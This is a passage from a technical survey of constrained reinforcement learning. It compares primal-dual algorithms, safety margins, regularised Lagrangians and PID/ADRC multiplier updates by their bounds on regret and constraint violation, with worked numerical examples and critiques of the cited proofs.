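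- SAH⁵/(ε²ξ²) under strict feasibility, where it may not exceed the threshold at all.

Buckley and colleagues obtained these rates for one constraint with a simulator that accepts any state and action. Liu, Li and Yang need only ordinary episodes, but they assume that the agent knows the reward and cost functions and, for the strict case, the slack.

The extra factor H²/ξ² again comes from a margin, which this time is fixed. A margin of Δ can cost HΔ/ξ in reward. To keep this loss at ε/2, the algorithm sets Δ = ξε/(2H). The average violation from estimation errors after K episodes is about √(SAH³/K), and it has to fall below Δ. This requires

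K ≥ SAH³/Δ² = 4SAH⁵/(ξ²ε²).

For S = 5, A = 2, H = 5, ξ = 1 and ε = 0.1, this gives 12.5 million episodes. For relaxed feasibility, replacing Δ with ε/2 gives 500,000. Both figures are calculated with the hidden constants set to 1, but the algorithm's confidence bonuses have constants of about 50 and 60.

Both rates are optimal up to logarithmic factors. Even without a constraint, finding a nearly optimal policy takes SAH³/ε² episodes in the worst case. For strict feasibility, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) proves the lower bound for learners with a simulator. The bound also applies to learning from episodes, because a simulator can generate episodes.

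Liu, Li and Yang's method runs a primal-dual loop within each episode. Using its estimated model, the agent alternates many times between finding the best policy for the current Lagrange multiplier and updating the multiplier, then runs the mixture of all these policies. It rounds the multiplier to a grid so that the proof needs to cover only finitely many values. In the example, the formula for the number of inner iterations under strict feasibility gives about 1.6 million, again ignoring constants, but the agent needs to repeat them only when its model changes.

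"Zero violation" here refers to the returned policy, which picks one of the K episode policies at random and follows it. Its expected cost is the average over the whole run, so the run's signed violation is also at most zero by the end, but it can be large before then. With the constants set to 1, the bound on it rises to about 31,000 after 3 million episodes and returns to zero only after 12.5 million. Individual policies in the mixture may also be unsafe. If the algorithm kept running with this fixed margin, it would lose up to ε/2 in reward in every further episode. OptPess-PrimalDual avoids this by shrinking its margin.

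### Zero violation on average

In *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021) also tighten the constraint by a fixed margin, but their guarantee is weaker because it holds only in expectation over training runs. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the returned policy has an expected cost of 0.4 in half of all training runs and 0.6 in the other half. The average is 0.5, so the zero-violation guarantee holds even though half the runs return a policy that violates the constraint.

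Their method needs a simulator and on the order of 1/ε² samples, whereas the best earlier method with zero violation, Triple-Q, needs 1/ε⁵. An extended version, *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2023), allows objectives that are not sums of rewards, such as visiting all states as evenly as possible. The sample count it reports for ordinary rewards is SAH⁶/(ξ²ε²), where H is the effective horizon. This is one factor of H above the lower bound of Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári.

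A margin also works for methods that adjust the parameters of a policy by gradient steps. *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Concave CMDP with Variance Reduction* (2022) uses a margin of the same order as its bound on the violation. The violation is then zero after a reasonably large number of iterations, and the order of the loss in reward does not change.

A fixed margin has to be chosen for a planned number of iterations. Kim and Lee (2023) avoid this in *Online Convex Optimization with Stochastic Constraints: Zero Constraint Violation and Bandit Feedback* with a margin of C/√t in round t and other settings that also change over time. Their learner sees the whole cost function after each round, as in the 2017 method of Yu, Neely and Wei. The margin lowers the bound on expected violation by C√T after T rounds and adds a term of the same order to the regret bound. If C is large enough,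 the expected signed violation is at most zero for every T beyond some fixed number of rounds. In the two-action example, their formula requires C to be about 190, so the margin takes 1.6 million rounds to shrink to half the slack.

In experiments, much smaller margins can be enough. Bai and colleagues tested their method on a queue with one server, room for five customers and two constraints, running it 200 times for 100,000 iterations each. With the margin, the average value of each constraint ended within its limit, and the reward was similar to the reward without the margin. Their settings imply a margin of about 0.0075, less than 4% of the slack of 0.2. They calculated the margin by setting an unspecified constant in their theorem to 0.02. They did not show that this value is large enough for the proof, so the theorem may not cover the experiment.

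## What if a safe episode may not offset an unsafe one?

In the two-action example, the agent that always plays the best response keeps switching between the risky and cautious actions once λ reaches 5/3. Between episodes 10,000 and 20,000, its signed violation stays at about 167, but its strong violation rises from 1,583 to 3,083.

### Why price and policy keep circling

One might blame the abrupt switching and expect a gradual policy update to settle down, but it doesn't. Let p be the probability of the risky action and x = log(p/(1 − p)). With the exponential update and the same step size for both variables, each episode changes them by

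x_{k+1} = x_k + η(1 − 0.6λ_k) and λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + η(0.6p_k − 0.3)).

For small η, these updates leave the quantity

0.6 log(1 + e^x) − 0.3x + 0.3λ² − λ

almost unchanged, so the pair (x, λ) moves around a closed loop and never approaches its centre at p = 0.5 and λ = 5/3. An agent that starts with equal probabilities and λ = 0 swings between p = 0.016 and p = 0.984, while λ swings between 0 and 10/3. One lap takes about 28.5/η episodes, or 2,850 for η = 0.01, and adds 333 units of strong violation. A smaller step size makes the laps slower but no smaller, and the strong violation still grows by about 0.117 per episode.

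Müller and colleagues saw the same behaviour in simulations. They generated a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps, in which actions with high rewards also tended to have high costs. The standard method's step size affected how fast it oscillated, but not the size of the oscillations. The standard method did better than theirs on the signed measures.

Averaging hides the oscillation because the average of the policies lies near the centre of the loop. The best-response agent takes the risky action in 5,278 of its 10,000 episodes, so a policy drawn at random from the run has an expected cost of 0.517. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that drawing from a mixture of policies requires storing them all, and that the one drawn may be badly unsafe. If the transitions are known, a single policy with the same expected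 reward and cost as the mixture can be computed, which removes both objections but does not undo any harm done during training.

Efroni and colleagues left open whether dual and primal-dual methods could have strong bounds. They attributed the weaker guarantee of their dual algorithm to the convergence theory of the underlying optimisation method, and suspected that their proof was not at fault. The loop supports their view, since no analysis can give the unmodified update a strong bound that grows more slowly than K, so getting such a bound requires changing the update.

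### A saddle point that holds the policy in place

Müller and colleagues add two terms to the Lagrangian:

L_τ(π, λ) = V_r(π) + λ(b − V_c(π)) + τ(E(π) + λ²/2).

E(π) is the entropy of the policy, the expected sum of −log π(a|s) over an episode, which is larger for more random policies. The method still maximises L_τ over the policy and minimises it over the Lagrange multiplier. The parameter τ > 0 sets the strength of both terms.

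Entropy removes the tie between the two actions. In the example, the best response to a price λ is now the policy with

log(p/(1 − p)) = (1 − 0.6λ)/τ.

At λ = 5/3 this gives only p = 0.5, whereas the ordinary Lagrangian has the same value for every p at that λ. The quadratic term ensures that each policy has a unique minimizing λ. Together, the two terms leave exactly one saddle point, a pair (π*_τ, λ*_τ) at which changing only the policy or only λ brings no improvement.

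The quadratic term also shifts the solution. At the saddle point, V_c(π*_τ) − b = τλ*_τ, so the policy violates the constraint slightly in every episode. Shrinking the multiplier caused the same bias earlier. The multiplier update is also the same as before, with τ as the strength of the shrinkage, except that the multiplier is now capped at U.

The policy update now uses action values that include the entropy. In the example, it multiplies x by 1 − ητ before adding η(1 − 0.6λ_k). The table shows the effect for η = 0.01. The last column applies to small swings around the saddle point.

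| τ | Price at the saddle point | Probability of risky action | Violation per episode | Episodes until swings shrink by two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.486 | 0.748 | 0.149 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.665 | 0.528 | 0.0166 | 10,500 |
| 0.001 | 1.667 | 0.503 | 0.0017 | 180,000 |

With τ = 0.1, the agent settles quickly, but its final policy accumulates as much strong violation as endless switching does. With τ = 0.001, the remaining violation is small, but the oscillation lasts longer than most runs. The step size η also matters because finite steps push the agent outwards. If η exceeds about 22τ, the swings in the example grow instead of shrinking.

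### The potential function

To prove that the current policy approaches the saddle point, Müller and colleagues track a potential function Φ_k. It is the sum of two distances:

- the Kullback-Leibler divergence of π_k from π*_τ, weighted by how often π*_τ visits each state
- half the squared distance between λ_k and λ*_τ.

When the values are exact, the argument has four steps.

1. **Bound the policy's shortfall.** Let D_k be the first of the two distances. At price λ_k, the saddle policy beats π_k on L_τ by at most ((1 − ητ)D_k − D_{k+1})/η, plus an error of order η. A large shortfall therefore forces the next policy closer to π*_τ.
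2. **Do the same for the price**, with its squared distance in place of D_k.
3. **Add the two bounds.** The left sides sum to L_τ(π*_τ, λ_k) − L_τ(π_k, λ*_τ), which is never negative because neither side can gain by leaving the saddle point. Hence, for some constant C,

   Φ_{k+1} ≤ (1 − ητ)Φ_k + Cη².

4. **Repeat over episodes.** The initial distance shrinks geometrically, and the errors add up to at most Cη/τ.

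The error in the first step is hard to bound because −log π(a|s) grows without bound as an action's probability approaches zero. An earlier analysis by Ding and colleagues (2023) covered a known model with a single constraint. It kept all probabilities above a fixed floor, which required solving a convex problem at every update. Müller and colleagues instead weight the errors by the action probabilities. Since p(log p)² stays bounded as the probability p goes to zero, they need no floor, and the update remains a simple formula.

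When the agent has to learn the model, it uses optimistic estimates of reward, cost and entropy. The estimation errors add a term of order ηU√K to Φ_k, ignoring factors of S, A and H.

A small potential limits the violation, but only through a square root. With several constraints, the bound for the policy in episode k is

violation ≤ H^(3/2) √(2Φ_k) + τU + (H²/ξ + τH log A)/U.

Because of the last term, the cap U must grow with K, so τ must fall faster. Müller and colleagues choose τ = K^(−1/7), U = (H/ξ)K^(1/14) and η proportional to K^(−5/7). The estimation error, τU and 1/U then each contribute violation of order K^(−1/14) per episode. Over K episodes, this gives a bound of order K^(13/14), or about K^0.93, on strong violation. Strong regret, which counts only the episodes with less reward than π*, has a bound of the same order. Both bounds hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

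This settled the open question, but the rate is very slow. For K = 10,000 and all constants set to 1, the bound is 5,180, which exceeds the example's maximum possible violation of 3,000. The bound per episode falls to 0.01 only after 10²⁸ episodes. In their simulations, Müller and colleagues tuned the parameters by hand because the theoretical values are too cautious to show a benefit in a run of ordinary length. They also say the algorithm needs no prior knowledge of the problem, but the theorem's settings for η and U depend on the slack.

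### Faster rates for the current policy

Much of the slowness comes from the growing cap. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* shows that a fixed cap of 2H(1 + log A)/ξ is enough. Every multiplier at the saddle point is then strictly below the cap, so each constraint's violation there is exactly τλ*_τ, as in the example. This allows τ to be of order ε instead of ε² to reach accuracy ε. In the comparable setting, the number of episodes falls from order ε^(−14) to ε^(−6), or from 10²⁸ to 10¹² for ε = 0.01. A 2024 method by Kitamura and colleagues also improves on the original rate, with strong regret and violation of order K^(6/7).

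Learning the model is one reason so many updates are still needed. If the agent can evaluate policies exactly, the method of Müller and colleagues needs order ε^(−10) updates. Lu and colleagues reduce this to ε^(−3.5) for long runs with discounted rewards, taking one policy step before each update of the Lagrange multiplier. With j policy steps, the rate is ε^(−(2 + 3/2^j)), so two steps give ε^(−2.75), and the rate approaches ε^(−2) as j grows. The proof requires a good starting policy, obtained by solving the first planning problem accurately.

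These results concern last-iterate convergence, meaning that the final policy is nearly optimal and nearly safe. A user who trains in a simulator and deploys the result needs this guarantee. Lu and colleagues compute the final policy afresh from the final dual variable, so their theorem does not limit the violation during training.

### Margins that cover the error in every episode

Regularisation leaves a small violation in every episode, and a pessimistic margin ε can remove it. At the saddle point of the tightened problem, V_c − b = τλ − ε. Setting ε = τλ* makes the equal mixture in the example the saddle point. With η = 0.01, τ = 0.1 and a margin of 1/6, the strong violation levels off at about 220.

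That margin depends on λ*, which the agent does not know. Using the upper bound of 10/3 instead of 5/3 would give a margin of 1/3. This exceeds the slack of 0.3, so no policy could meet the tightened threshold. With τ = 0.01, the same bound gives a margin of 0.033, which is feasible and lowers reward by about 0.028 per episode, but the oscillation takes ten times as long to fade.

*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* resolves this by letting the margin, τ and η all shrink during the run. Its algorithm, FlexDOME, otherwise resembles that of Müller and colleagues, with a fixed cap of 4H/ξ. For strong violation it isn't enough that the margins cancel the errors in total, as they do in OptPess-PrimalDual. The margin has to cover the error separately in each episode:

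violation in episode k ≤ max(0, H^(3/2) √(2Φ_k) + (4H/ξ)τ_k − ε_k).

FlexDOME uses η_k = k^(−5/6) and τ_k = k^(−1/6), so the potential contracts by a factor of 1 − 1/k in episode k. The parts of the error then shrink at different rates:

| Source of error | Size in episode k |
|---|---|
| Initial distance from the saddle point | k^(−1/2) |
| Finite steps | k^(−1/3) |
| Estimation | k^(−1/6) |
| Regularisation | k^(−1/6) |

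A margin of order k^(−1/6), with an extra logarithmic factor and a large enough constant, eventually exceeds their sum. After that, the bound on the violation is zero in every episode, so the strong violation is constant up to logarithmic factors. Each margin can reduce the reward by Hε_k/ξ, and these losses add up to strong regret of order K^(5/6).

The constant is so large that for five states, two actions, five steps, ξ = 1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives a first margin of about 18,000, although an episode's total cost is at most 5. The margin takes about 4.5 × 10²⁸ episodes to fall to half the slack, and the proof allows the maximum violation in all of them. OptPess-PrimalDual needs 550 million episodes to reach the same point.

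The proof also seems incomplete. The saddle point moves whenever the margin and τ shrink, but the printed contraction lemma has no term for this movement. In the example, the saddle point moves by order k^(−7/6) in episode k, while the lemma contracts the agent's distance from it at rate 1/k. The argument can therefore only bound that distance by order k^(−1/6), which is the same order as the margin. A larger margin would not automatically cover the distance, because it would also make the saddle point move further.

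A separate theorem states that FlexDOME's current policy becomes strictly safe and loses at most order ε in reward after about ε^(−4) log(1/ε) episodes. The proof assumes the agent knows the costs and transition probabilities. If the agent must learn them, the error of order k^(−1/6) suggests about ε^(−6) episodes instead.

The experiments show that the idea can work with much smaller margins. They used random problems with 20 states, five actions and five steps, in which each action's cost equalled its reward of 0 or 1. The agent had to achieve at least half as many cost-free steps as the safest policy. Each algorithm ran for 80,000 episodes with five random seeds. The agent knew the threshold in one version and saw only noisy observations of it in the other, with a standard deviation of half the mean.

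With the noisy threshold, only FlexDOME kept the violation per episode near zero. The standard primal-dual method and Kitamura and colleagues' method oscillated, and their strong violation kept growing. With the known threshold, FlexDOME was again the safest but lost slightly more reward than Kitamura and colleagues' method. Without the regularisation, FlexDOME also oscillated severely.

These runs used the theoretical margin scaled by 10⁻⁵ and the exploration bonuses scaled by 10⁻³. Even with the largest possible slack, 2.5, the unscaled margin would have been about 4,900 in the last episode, compared with 0.049 after scaling. The experiments therefore do not test the theorem, though they support combining a margin with regularisation.

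### Pricing only the excess

A different change to the objective makes the exact price unnecessary. Suppose the agent pays only for cost above the threshold and earns no credit for staying below it:

V_r(π) − λ max(0, V_c(π) − b).

In the example, the best policy for this objective is p = 0.5 for *every* λ above 5/3. By contrast, under the ordinary Lagrangian, a λ that is slightly too high makes the cautious action best.

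The new objective is not a sum of rewards over steps, so the agent can't plan by working backwards in the usual way. A method that updates its policy gradually avoids this problem by checking the current policy's estimated cost. If the estimate is above b, the next update gives cost a weight of λ, and otherwise it gives cost a weight of zero. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) replaces the positive part with a linear term in its analysis, and its dual variable accumulates only positive estimated violations.

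We can try such an update on the example with known costs and both step sizes at 0.01. The first 1,425 episodes follow the original loop, while λ rises to 10/3 and the strong violation reaches 333. After that, λ hardly changes and p alternates between values within 0.0025 of 0.5. The remaining 8,575 episodes add less than 10 to the strong violation, whereas the original method's total reaches about 1,330.

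The gradual policy update is essential here. If the agent played the best response to a Lagrange multiplier that never decreases, it would switch to the cautious action after 556 episodes and never return. Its strong violation would stay at 167, but it would lose about 4,400 units of reward over the run.

When the agent has to learn the costs, its strong violation is at most the sum of two terms:

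Σ max(0, V_c(π_k) − Ṽ_c(π_k)) + Σ max(0, Ṽ_c(π_k) − b).

The first term is the total underestimation of costs, which the usual confidence-set argument bounds at order √K. The second is the positive violation under the agent's own estimates, which the policy update has to keep small. This decomposition does not rule out a strong bound of order √K.

Two policy-based methods from 2025, one by Stradi and colleagues and one by Zhu and colleagues, achieve √K bounds in both strong measures without needing the user to supply a safe policy. A 2023 method by Müller and colleagues has the same rates, but it needs a known strictly safe policy and more computation. It uses an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty on the squared violation to the usual Lagrange multiplier term.

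Ghosh and colleagues (2024) search for the right multiplier λ within each episode instead of updating it afterwards. In the example, entropy makes this search easy because, with τ = 0.01, the cost of the best response falls continuously as λ rises. An agent that knows the costs can halve the interval from 0 to 10/3 fifteen times and find a policy whose cost is within 0.001 of the threshold. In general the search is much harder, and Müller and colleagues report that the method needs exponential running time for its guarantee.

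The table compares the main results. Rates omit logarithms and all factors other than K.

| Method | Strong regret | Strong violation | Last-iterate guarantee | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear programming | √K | √K | no | a constrained planning problem in every episode |
| Müller and colleagues, 2023 | √K | √K | no | a known strictly safe policy |
| Müller and colleagues, 2024 | K^0.93 | K^0.93 | yes | known slack |
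| Kitamura and colleagues, 2024 | K^(6/7) | K^(6/7) | yes | a strictly safe policy exists |
| Stradi and colleagues, 2025; Zhu and colleagues, 2025 | √K | √K | no | no safe policy supplied |
| FlexDOME, 2026 | K^(5/6) | near-constant | yes | known slack |

For a user who cares about harm during training, the √K methods balance regret and violation better at realistic run lengths. With constants set to 1, their bounds on strong regret and strong violation are each 100 over 10,000 episodes, while FlexDOME's regret term alone is 2,150. They lack a last-iterate guarantee, but this is less serious than it would be for a method with only a signed bound. A strong bound limits how many of the run's policies are badly unsafe, so a policy drawn at random is probably close to safe, whereas a signed bound allows about half of the policies to be badly unsafe.

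CV-OPS, the algorithm of Stradi and colleagues, at least matches FlexDOME's near-constant violation. It combines constant strong violation with regret of order √K, but that regret is signed, and the safety guarantee counts a coin toss as part of the policy. A user who wants every deployed policy to be safe without such a toss, and also wants the policy to converge, still has to accept the slower rate.

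## Do the guarantees survive in large state spaces and neural networks?

The bounds for small problems grow with the number of states, and visit counts help only if the agent returns to the same states many times. A robot with a camera may never record the same image twice. A guarantee for such an agent needs an assumption about what can be learned about one state from data on another.

### An ellipsoid instead of visit counts

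A linear model describes each state-action pair by d known numbers, its features φ(s, a), and assumes that the expected cost is a weighted sum φ(s, a)·w with unknown weights w. *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses* also assumes that the probability of moving to s′ is φ(s, a)·ψ(s′), where ψ is unknown. The number of states can then be arbitrarily large.

The agent estimates w by regularised least squares. If its past visits had features φ_1, …, φ_n and costs c_1, …, c_n, it computes

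Λ = I + Σ φ_i φ_iᵀ and ŵ = Λ⁻¹ Σ φ_i c_i.

The confidence set contains all weights w with

(w − ŵ)ᵀ Λ (w − ŵ) ≤ β².

This is an ellipsoid around ŵ, narrow in directions with many observations and wide in directions with few. If it contains the true weights, the estimated cost of a pair with features φ is wrong by at most

β √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ).

When every pair has its own feature, the square root equals 1/√(n + 1) after n visits, which is the count-based radius. When pairs share features, the agent also learns about pairs it has never tried. Suppose it has seen the features (1, 0) 99 times and (0, 1) three times. The square root is then 0.1 for the first, 0.5 for the second, and 0.40 for an untried pair with features (0.6, 0.8).

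If no feature vector is longer than 1, these square roots sum to at most √(2dK log(1 + K/d)) over K visits. For d = 10 and K = 10,000, the bound is about 1,175, regardless of the number of states.

### Value estimates that reuse the data

Transitions are harder to estimate than costs. For any fixed function V of the next state, the expected value of V(s′) is also linear in φ(s, a), so the agent can estimate it by regressing V(s′) on the features of past visits, and the errors are martingale differences. But the agent needs the expected value of its own estimate V̂, which it computed from the same visits, so V̂ may be high at the states that came up often by luck.

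The usual remedy is a covering argument. The proof fixes a finite collection of N functions in advance, dense enough that V̂ always lies close to one of them. It applies the concentration inequality to each function with failure probability δ/N, so the factor log(1/δ) in the squared radius becomes log(N/δ).

If the policy depends only on the latest estimates, about d weights and a d × d matrix determine V̂, so log N is of order d². For d = 10, that is up to 110 numbers. With 1,000 grid values for each, log N is about 760, while log(1/δ) is 4.6 at δ = 0.01.

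The dual variable λ affects this count because the policy weights each action by the exponential of its estimated reward minus λ times its estimated cost. The larger λ is, the more a small change in the cost estimate changes the policy, and the finer the grid must be. No finite grid works if λ is unbounded. A crude bound such as ηHK is enough here, since it enters only through a logarithm, but a tighter one is needed if the agent estimates reward and λ-weighted cost as one combined value, as in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*. The range of that value grows with λ, and the confidence radius grows in proportion.

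### When the rewards change between episodes

Two 2026 algorithms assume linear structure and allow rewards to change arbitrarily, with the agent seeing them in full after each episode. Capping λ does not work here because the proof for a cap compares all episodes with a single Lagrangian. Both algorithms instead shrink λ slightly in every episode and bound it with a drift argument, so the user does not have to supply the slack.

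Like the method of Qiu and colleagues, both algorithms mix in a fraction 1/K of uniformly random play, which keeps the Kullback-Leibler divergence in the drift argument finite.

In the linear model, mixing interferes with the covering argument. Without mixing, the policy depends on the sum of all past value estimates, which can be described with about d² numbers. Each mixing adds another exponential term, and earlier terms must be increasingly precise for the proof to work. After n mixings, log N is of order n²d², so mixing in every episode would make the confidence radius proportional to K.

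*Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses* therefore mixes only once every M episodes. Mixing less often reduces the total estimation error, which is of order √K · K/M, but λ/η can then reach order M. These two terms are of the same order when M = K^(3/4), or 1,000 episodes for K = 10,000. With this choice of M, regret and signed violation are both of order K^(3/4) with probability at least 1 − δ.

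The largest term in the violation bound is dH⁵K^(3/4)/ξ. It arises because the algorithm returns to uniform play and resets λ to zero whenever the determinant of Λ has doubled at some step. This happens about dH times, ignoring logarithmic factors, and each reset erases λ's record of up to H⁴K^(3/4)/ξ units of violation. For d = H = 10 and ξ = 1, the term falls below the largest possible total cost only after 10²⁰ episodes.

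The printed settings would also prevent the agent from learning in any practical run. The algorithm scales uncertain features towards zero, and its constants keep features of length 1 practically at zero for 100,000 episodes. All value estimates are then zero, so the agent acts at random and λ never rises. In ten simulated runs of that length on a job-scheduling problem, however, violation rose quickly and later returned to zero, so the experiments probably used much smaller constants. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* improves the rate for this setting, as its title indicates.

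*Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards* avoids the covering argument by assuming a different structure. The transition probability is φ(s, a, s′)·w, with known features for each possible transition and a single unknown vector w per step. The agent estimates w itself. For each new transition, it uses a value function that does not depend on the outcome of that transition, so the errors are martingale differences without any grid. The policy can then be mixed in every episode, and the bounds are, up to logarithms,

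- regret: (dH^(3/2) + √d·H² + H⁵/ξ²)√K
- signed violation: (dH^(3/2) + √d·H² + H³/ξ)√K.

The first term matches the known lower bound for learning without constraints. The algorithm achieves this by giving less weight to observations with high estimated variance. But this term dominates the regret only when d is at least of order H^(7/2)/ξ², which is about 3,200 for H = 10 and ξ = 1. In 20 simulations of 2,000 episodes, the algorithm had lower regret and violation than the one for linear models. The new algorithm's running time may grow with the number of states, unless there is a fast way to sum over next states.

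### Learned features, and runs without episodes

Zhou and colleagues assume that good features exist but that the agent has to find them. Their algorithm fits a model by maximum likelihood, choosing from a finite class that must contain the true transitions. To collect varied data, it acts at random with probability k^(−p) in round k. The returned policies have regret and signed violation of order K^(1/2+p), and the random actions add K^(1−p). Setting p = 0 gives the √K rate for returned policies, while p = 1/4 gives the K^(3/4) rate that includes exploration. Neither rate includes the steps that bring the agent to the states it samples.

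To bound strong violation, the agent tries increasing values of the dual variable λ within each round and returns the first policy whose pessimistic cost estimate meets the threshold. If no policy meets it by λ = K^(1/4), the agent returns the last one it tried. The proof also assumes that the best action's score is clearly separated from the others.

The bounds depend only on the logarithm of the finite class's size, but even that is large for a neural network. A network with a million 32-bit weights can take 2^(32,000,000) forms, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 22 million. The pessimistic estimate includes an allowance for model error of order √(AH · 22,000,000/k) in round k, on a scale where total cost lies between 0 and 1. With A = 5, H = 10, uniform exploration and the unspecified constant set to 1, the allowance takes about 110 billion rounds to fall to 0.1.

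*Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* studies tasks that never restart. The algorithm has a single run of T steps, and some policy can get from any state to any other, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good. The algorithm divides the run into blocks of H steps and updates λ after each block. Planning one block at a time adds a roughly constant amount to the regret and violation bounds per block, or T/H in total. The large updates to λ add about √(HT). Blocks of length T^(1/3) balance these two terms and give regret and violation of order T^(2/3). A run of a million steps would have 10,000 blocks of 100 steps and an average violation of order 0.01 per step.

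This violation bound covers the costs the agent actually incurs, not only their expectation. The user must supply the slack and a limit on how strongly the starting state affects future reward and cost. The best earlier rate for linear models was T^(3/4), and no computationally efficient method is known to reach √T.

| Setting | Regret | Violation | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear mixture model, changing rewards | √K | √K | signed |
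| Linear model, changing rewards | K^(3/4) | K^(3/4) | signed |
| Learned features, returned policies | √K | √K | signed |
| Learned features, exploration included | K^(3/4) | K^(3/4) | signed |
| Learned features, returned policies | K^(3/4) | √K | strong |
| Learned features, exploration included | K^(7/8) | K^(7/8) | strong |
| Linear model, no episodes | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | signed, incurred cost |

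### What breaks with a neural network

A neural network policy has parameters that training adjusts by gradient steps. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, show that this makes the problem non-convex. Averaging the parameters of two safe policies, for example, can produce an unsafe one. They nevertheless prove a global guarantee for policies with a separate parameter for every state-action pair, where their gradient step is the exponential update of OptPrimalDual-CMDP. With exact values and effective horizon H, the average violation after K updates is at most

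(2/ξ + 4ξ) H²/√K.

The bound does not depend on the number of states or actions. For H = 10 and ξ = 1, it falls to 0.1 after 36 million updates. For neural networks and other restricted classes of policies, Ding and colleagues prove the same rate plus an approximation error that further training does not remove. An error of 0.01 per episode would allow the total violation to grow by 0.01K over K episodes.

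Part of the high-probability argument needs no assumption about the policy at all. If λ has no cap and the update uses the incurred cost of each episode, then with probability at least 1 − δ

Σ (V_c(π_k) − b) ≤ λ_{K+1}/η + H √(K log(1/δ)/2).

This holds for neural networks too, as long as the agent fixes each policy before running the episode. A user can therefore compute a bound at the end of training, though it may be loose. For 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps with costs up to 1 per step, the noise term at δ = 0.01 is about 15 per episode.

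What is missing is a limit on λ *before* training. The drift argument assumed that the agent does at least as well on the Lagrangian as a strictly safe policy π̄. Gradient training may end up worse. If it falls short by at most e_r + λ_k e_c, the earlier calculation becomes

V_c(π_k) − b ≤ −(ξ − e_c) + (H + e_r)/λ_k.

The multiplier λ still falls on average once it is high enough, but only if e_c is smaller than the slack. In the two-action example, suppose the network never lowers the probability of the risky action below 0.4. The cost can still fall to 0.44, so λ stays bounded. If the minimum probability is 0.6 instead, the cost never falls below 0.56 and λ rises forever. No general theorem gives e_c for a network in advance.

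Neural networks also lack valid confidence sets. One could build an ellipsoid from the features in a network's last layer, but the formula assumes fixed features, and training keeps changing them. Without a valid set, the agent has no guarantee that its cost estimates are optimistic, or that their errors shrink as it gathers data.

Strong duality can also fail, because a restricted class of policies may not contain the mixtures it relies on. Some algorithms, such as DDPG and TD3, train deterministic policies. In the two-action example, a deterministic policy can meet the threshold on average only by switching back and forth between the actions. Robots with continuous actions may avoid this problem if an intermediate action has an intermediate cost.

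### Overshoot and oscillation on control benchmarks

Practical implementations also use updates that differ from the analysed ones. *Lagrangian Methods*, in the documentation for the SafePO software library, gives an example with a cost limit of 25, an initial λ of 0.001 and a step size of 0.035. With the plain update, a single measured cost of 50 would raise λ to 0.876. The code also divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, which keeps policy updates from growing with λ. But episodes with different values of λ then get different weights in the policy's regret bound, so the terms with λ_k no longer cancel in the comparison argument.

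The *Lagrangian Methods* page in the documentation for OmniSafe, another library, warns that a large initial λ or step size can lead to low reward, while small ones can lead to constraint violations. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, studied a range of tasks and also found performance highly sensitive to λ.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, used control theory to explain the oscillation. The plain update is an integral controller, which reacts only to the accumulated error, so it acts late. In the closed loop of the two-action example, λ is at its highest, 10/3, just when the policy has come back to the threshold. Stooke and colleagues added a term proportional to the current violation and another that responds to its rate of change,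 as in the PID controllers common in industry.

The example shows why it helps to add a proportional term to the multiplier, making it λ_k + κ(V_c(π_k) − b). With κ = 1, η = 0.01, exact costs and the gradual policy update, small swings shrink by two thirds in about 2,200 episodes. The policy settles exactly at the threshold, because λ_k stops changing only when the violation is zero. Regularisation with τ = 0.1 took only 1,000 episodes but left a violation of 0.149 in every episode. With sampled costs, however, the proportional term makes the multiplier jump by up to 1 between episodes, compared with 0.005 without it.

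Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, used active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which also estimates and cancels unexplained changes in cost. They compared three ways of updating the Lagrange multiplier on simulated driving tasks, using several standard learning algorithms and five random seeds. The table shows the share of violations during training.

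| Learning algorithm and task | Plain update | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, CarPush | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| TRPO, CarPush | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| TD3, CarPush | 81% | 70% | 41% |
| PPO, RacecarGoal | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO, RacecarGoal | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| TD3, RacecarGoal | 75% | 73% | 71% |

ADRC had the lowest violation rate in every row, but the agents still violated the limit often. The spread between seeds was large, about 20 percentage points for PPO on RacecarGoal. In a separate sensitivity test, the plain update with TRPO had a rate of 87% on RacecarGoal instead of 64%.

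The ADRC update starts with a loose threshold near the agent's current cost and tightens it gradually, whereas a pessimistic margin is largest at the start. Zhang and colleagues argue that enforcing the final limit from the start makes λ overshoot. When they removed the gradual tightening, PPO's violation rate on RacecarGoal rose from 33% to 65%.

They describe the method as robust to its settings because every tested value did better than the older updates, but the differences between settings were still large. Raising one gain from 0.01 to 1 increased the violation rate from 20% to 70%, and tightening the threshold two and a half times as fast increased it from 33% to 63%.

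Their theorems concern a simplified model in which the Lagrange multiplier directly changes the acceleration of the cost. The printed model has a sign error that makes a higher multiplier push the cost up, but the final update formula matches the corrected sign. The theorems show that ADRC tracks disturbances in this model better than an integral controller does, but they do not bound a learning agent's constraint violation.

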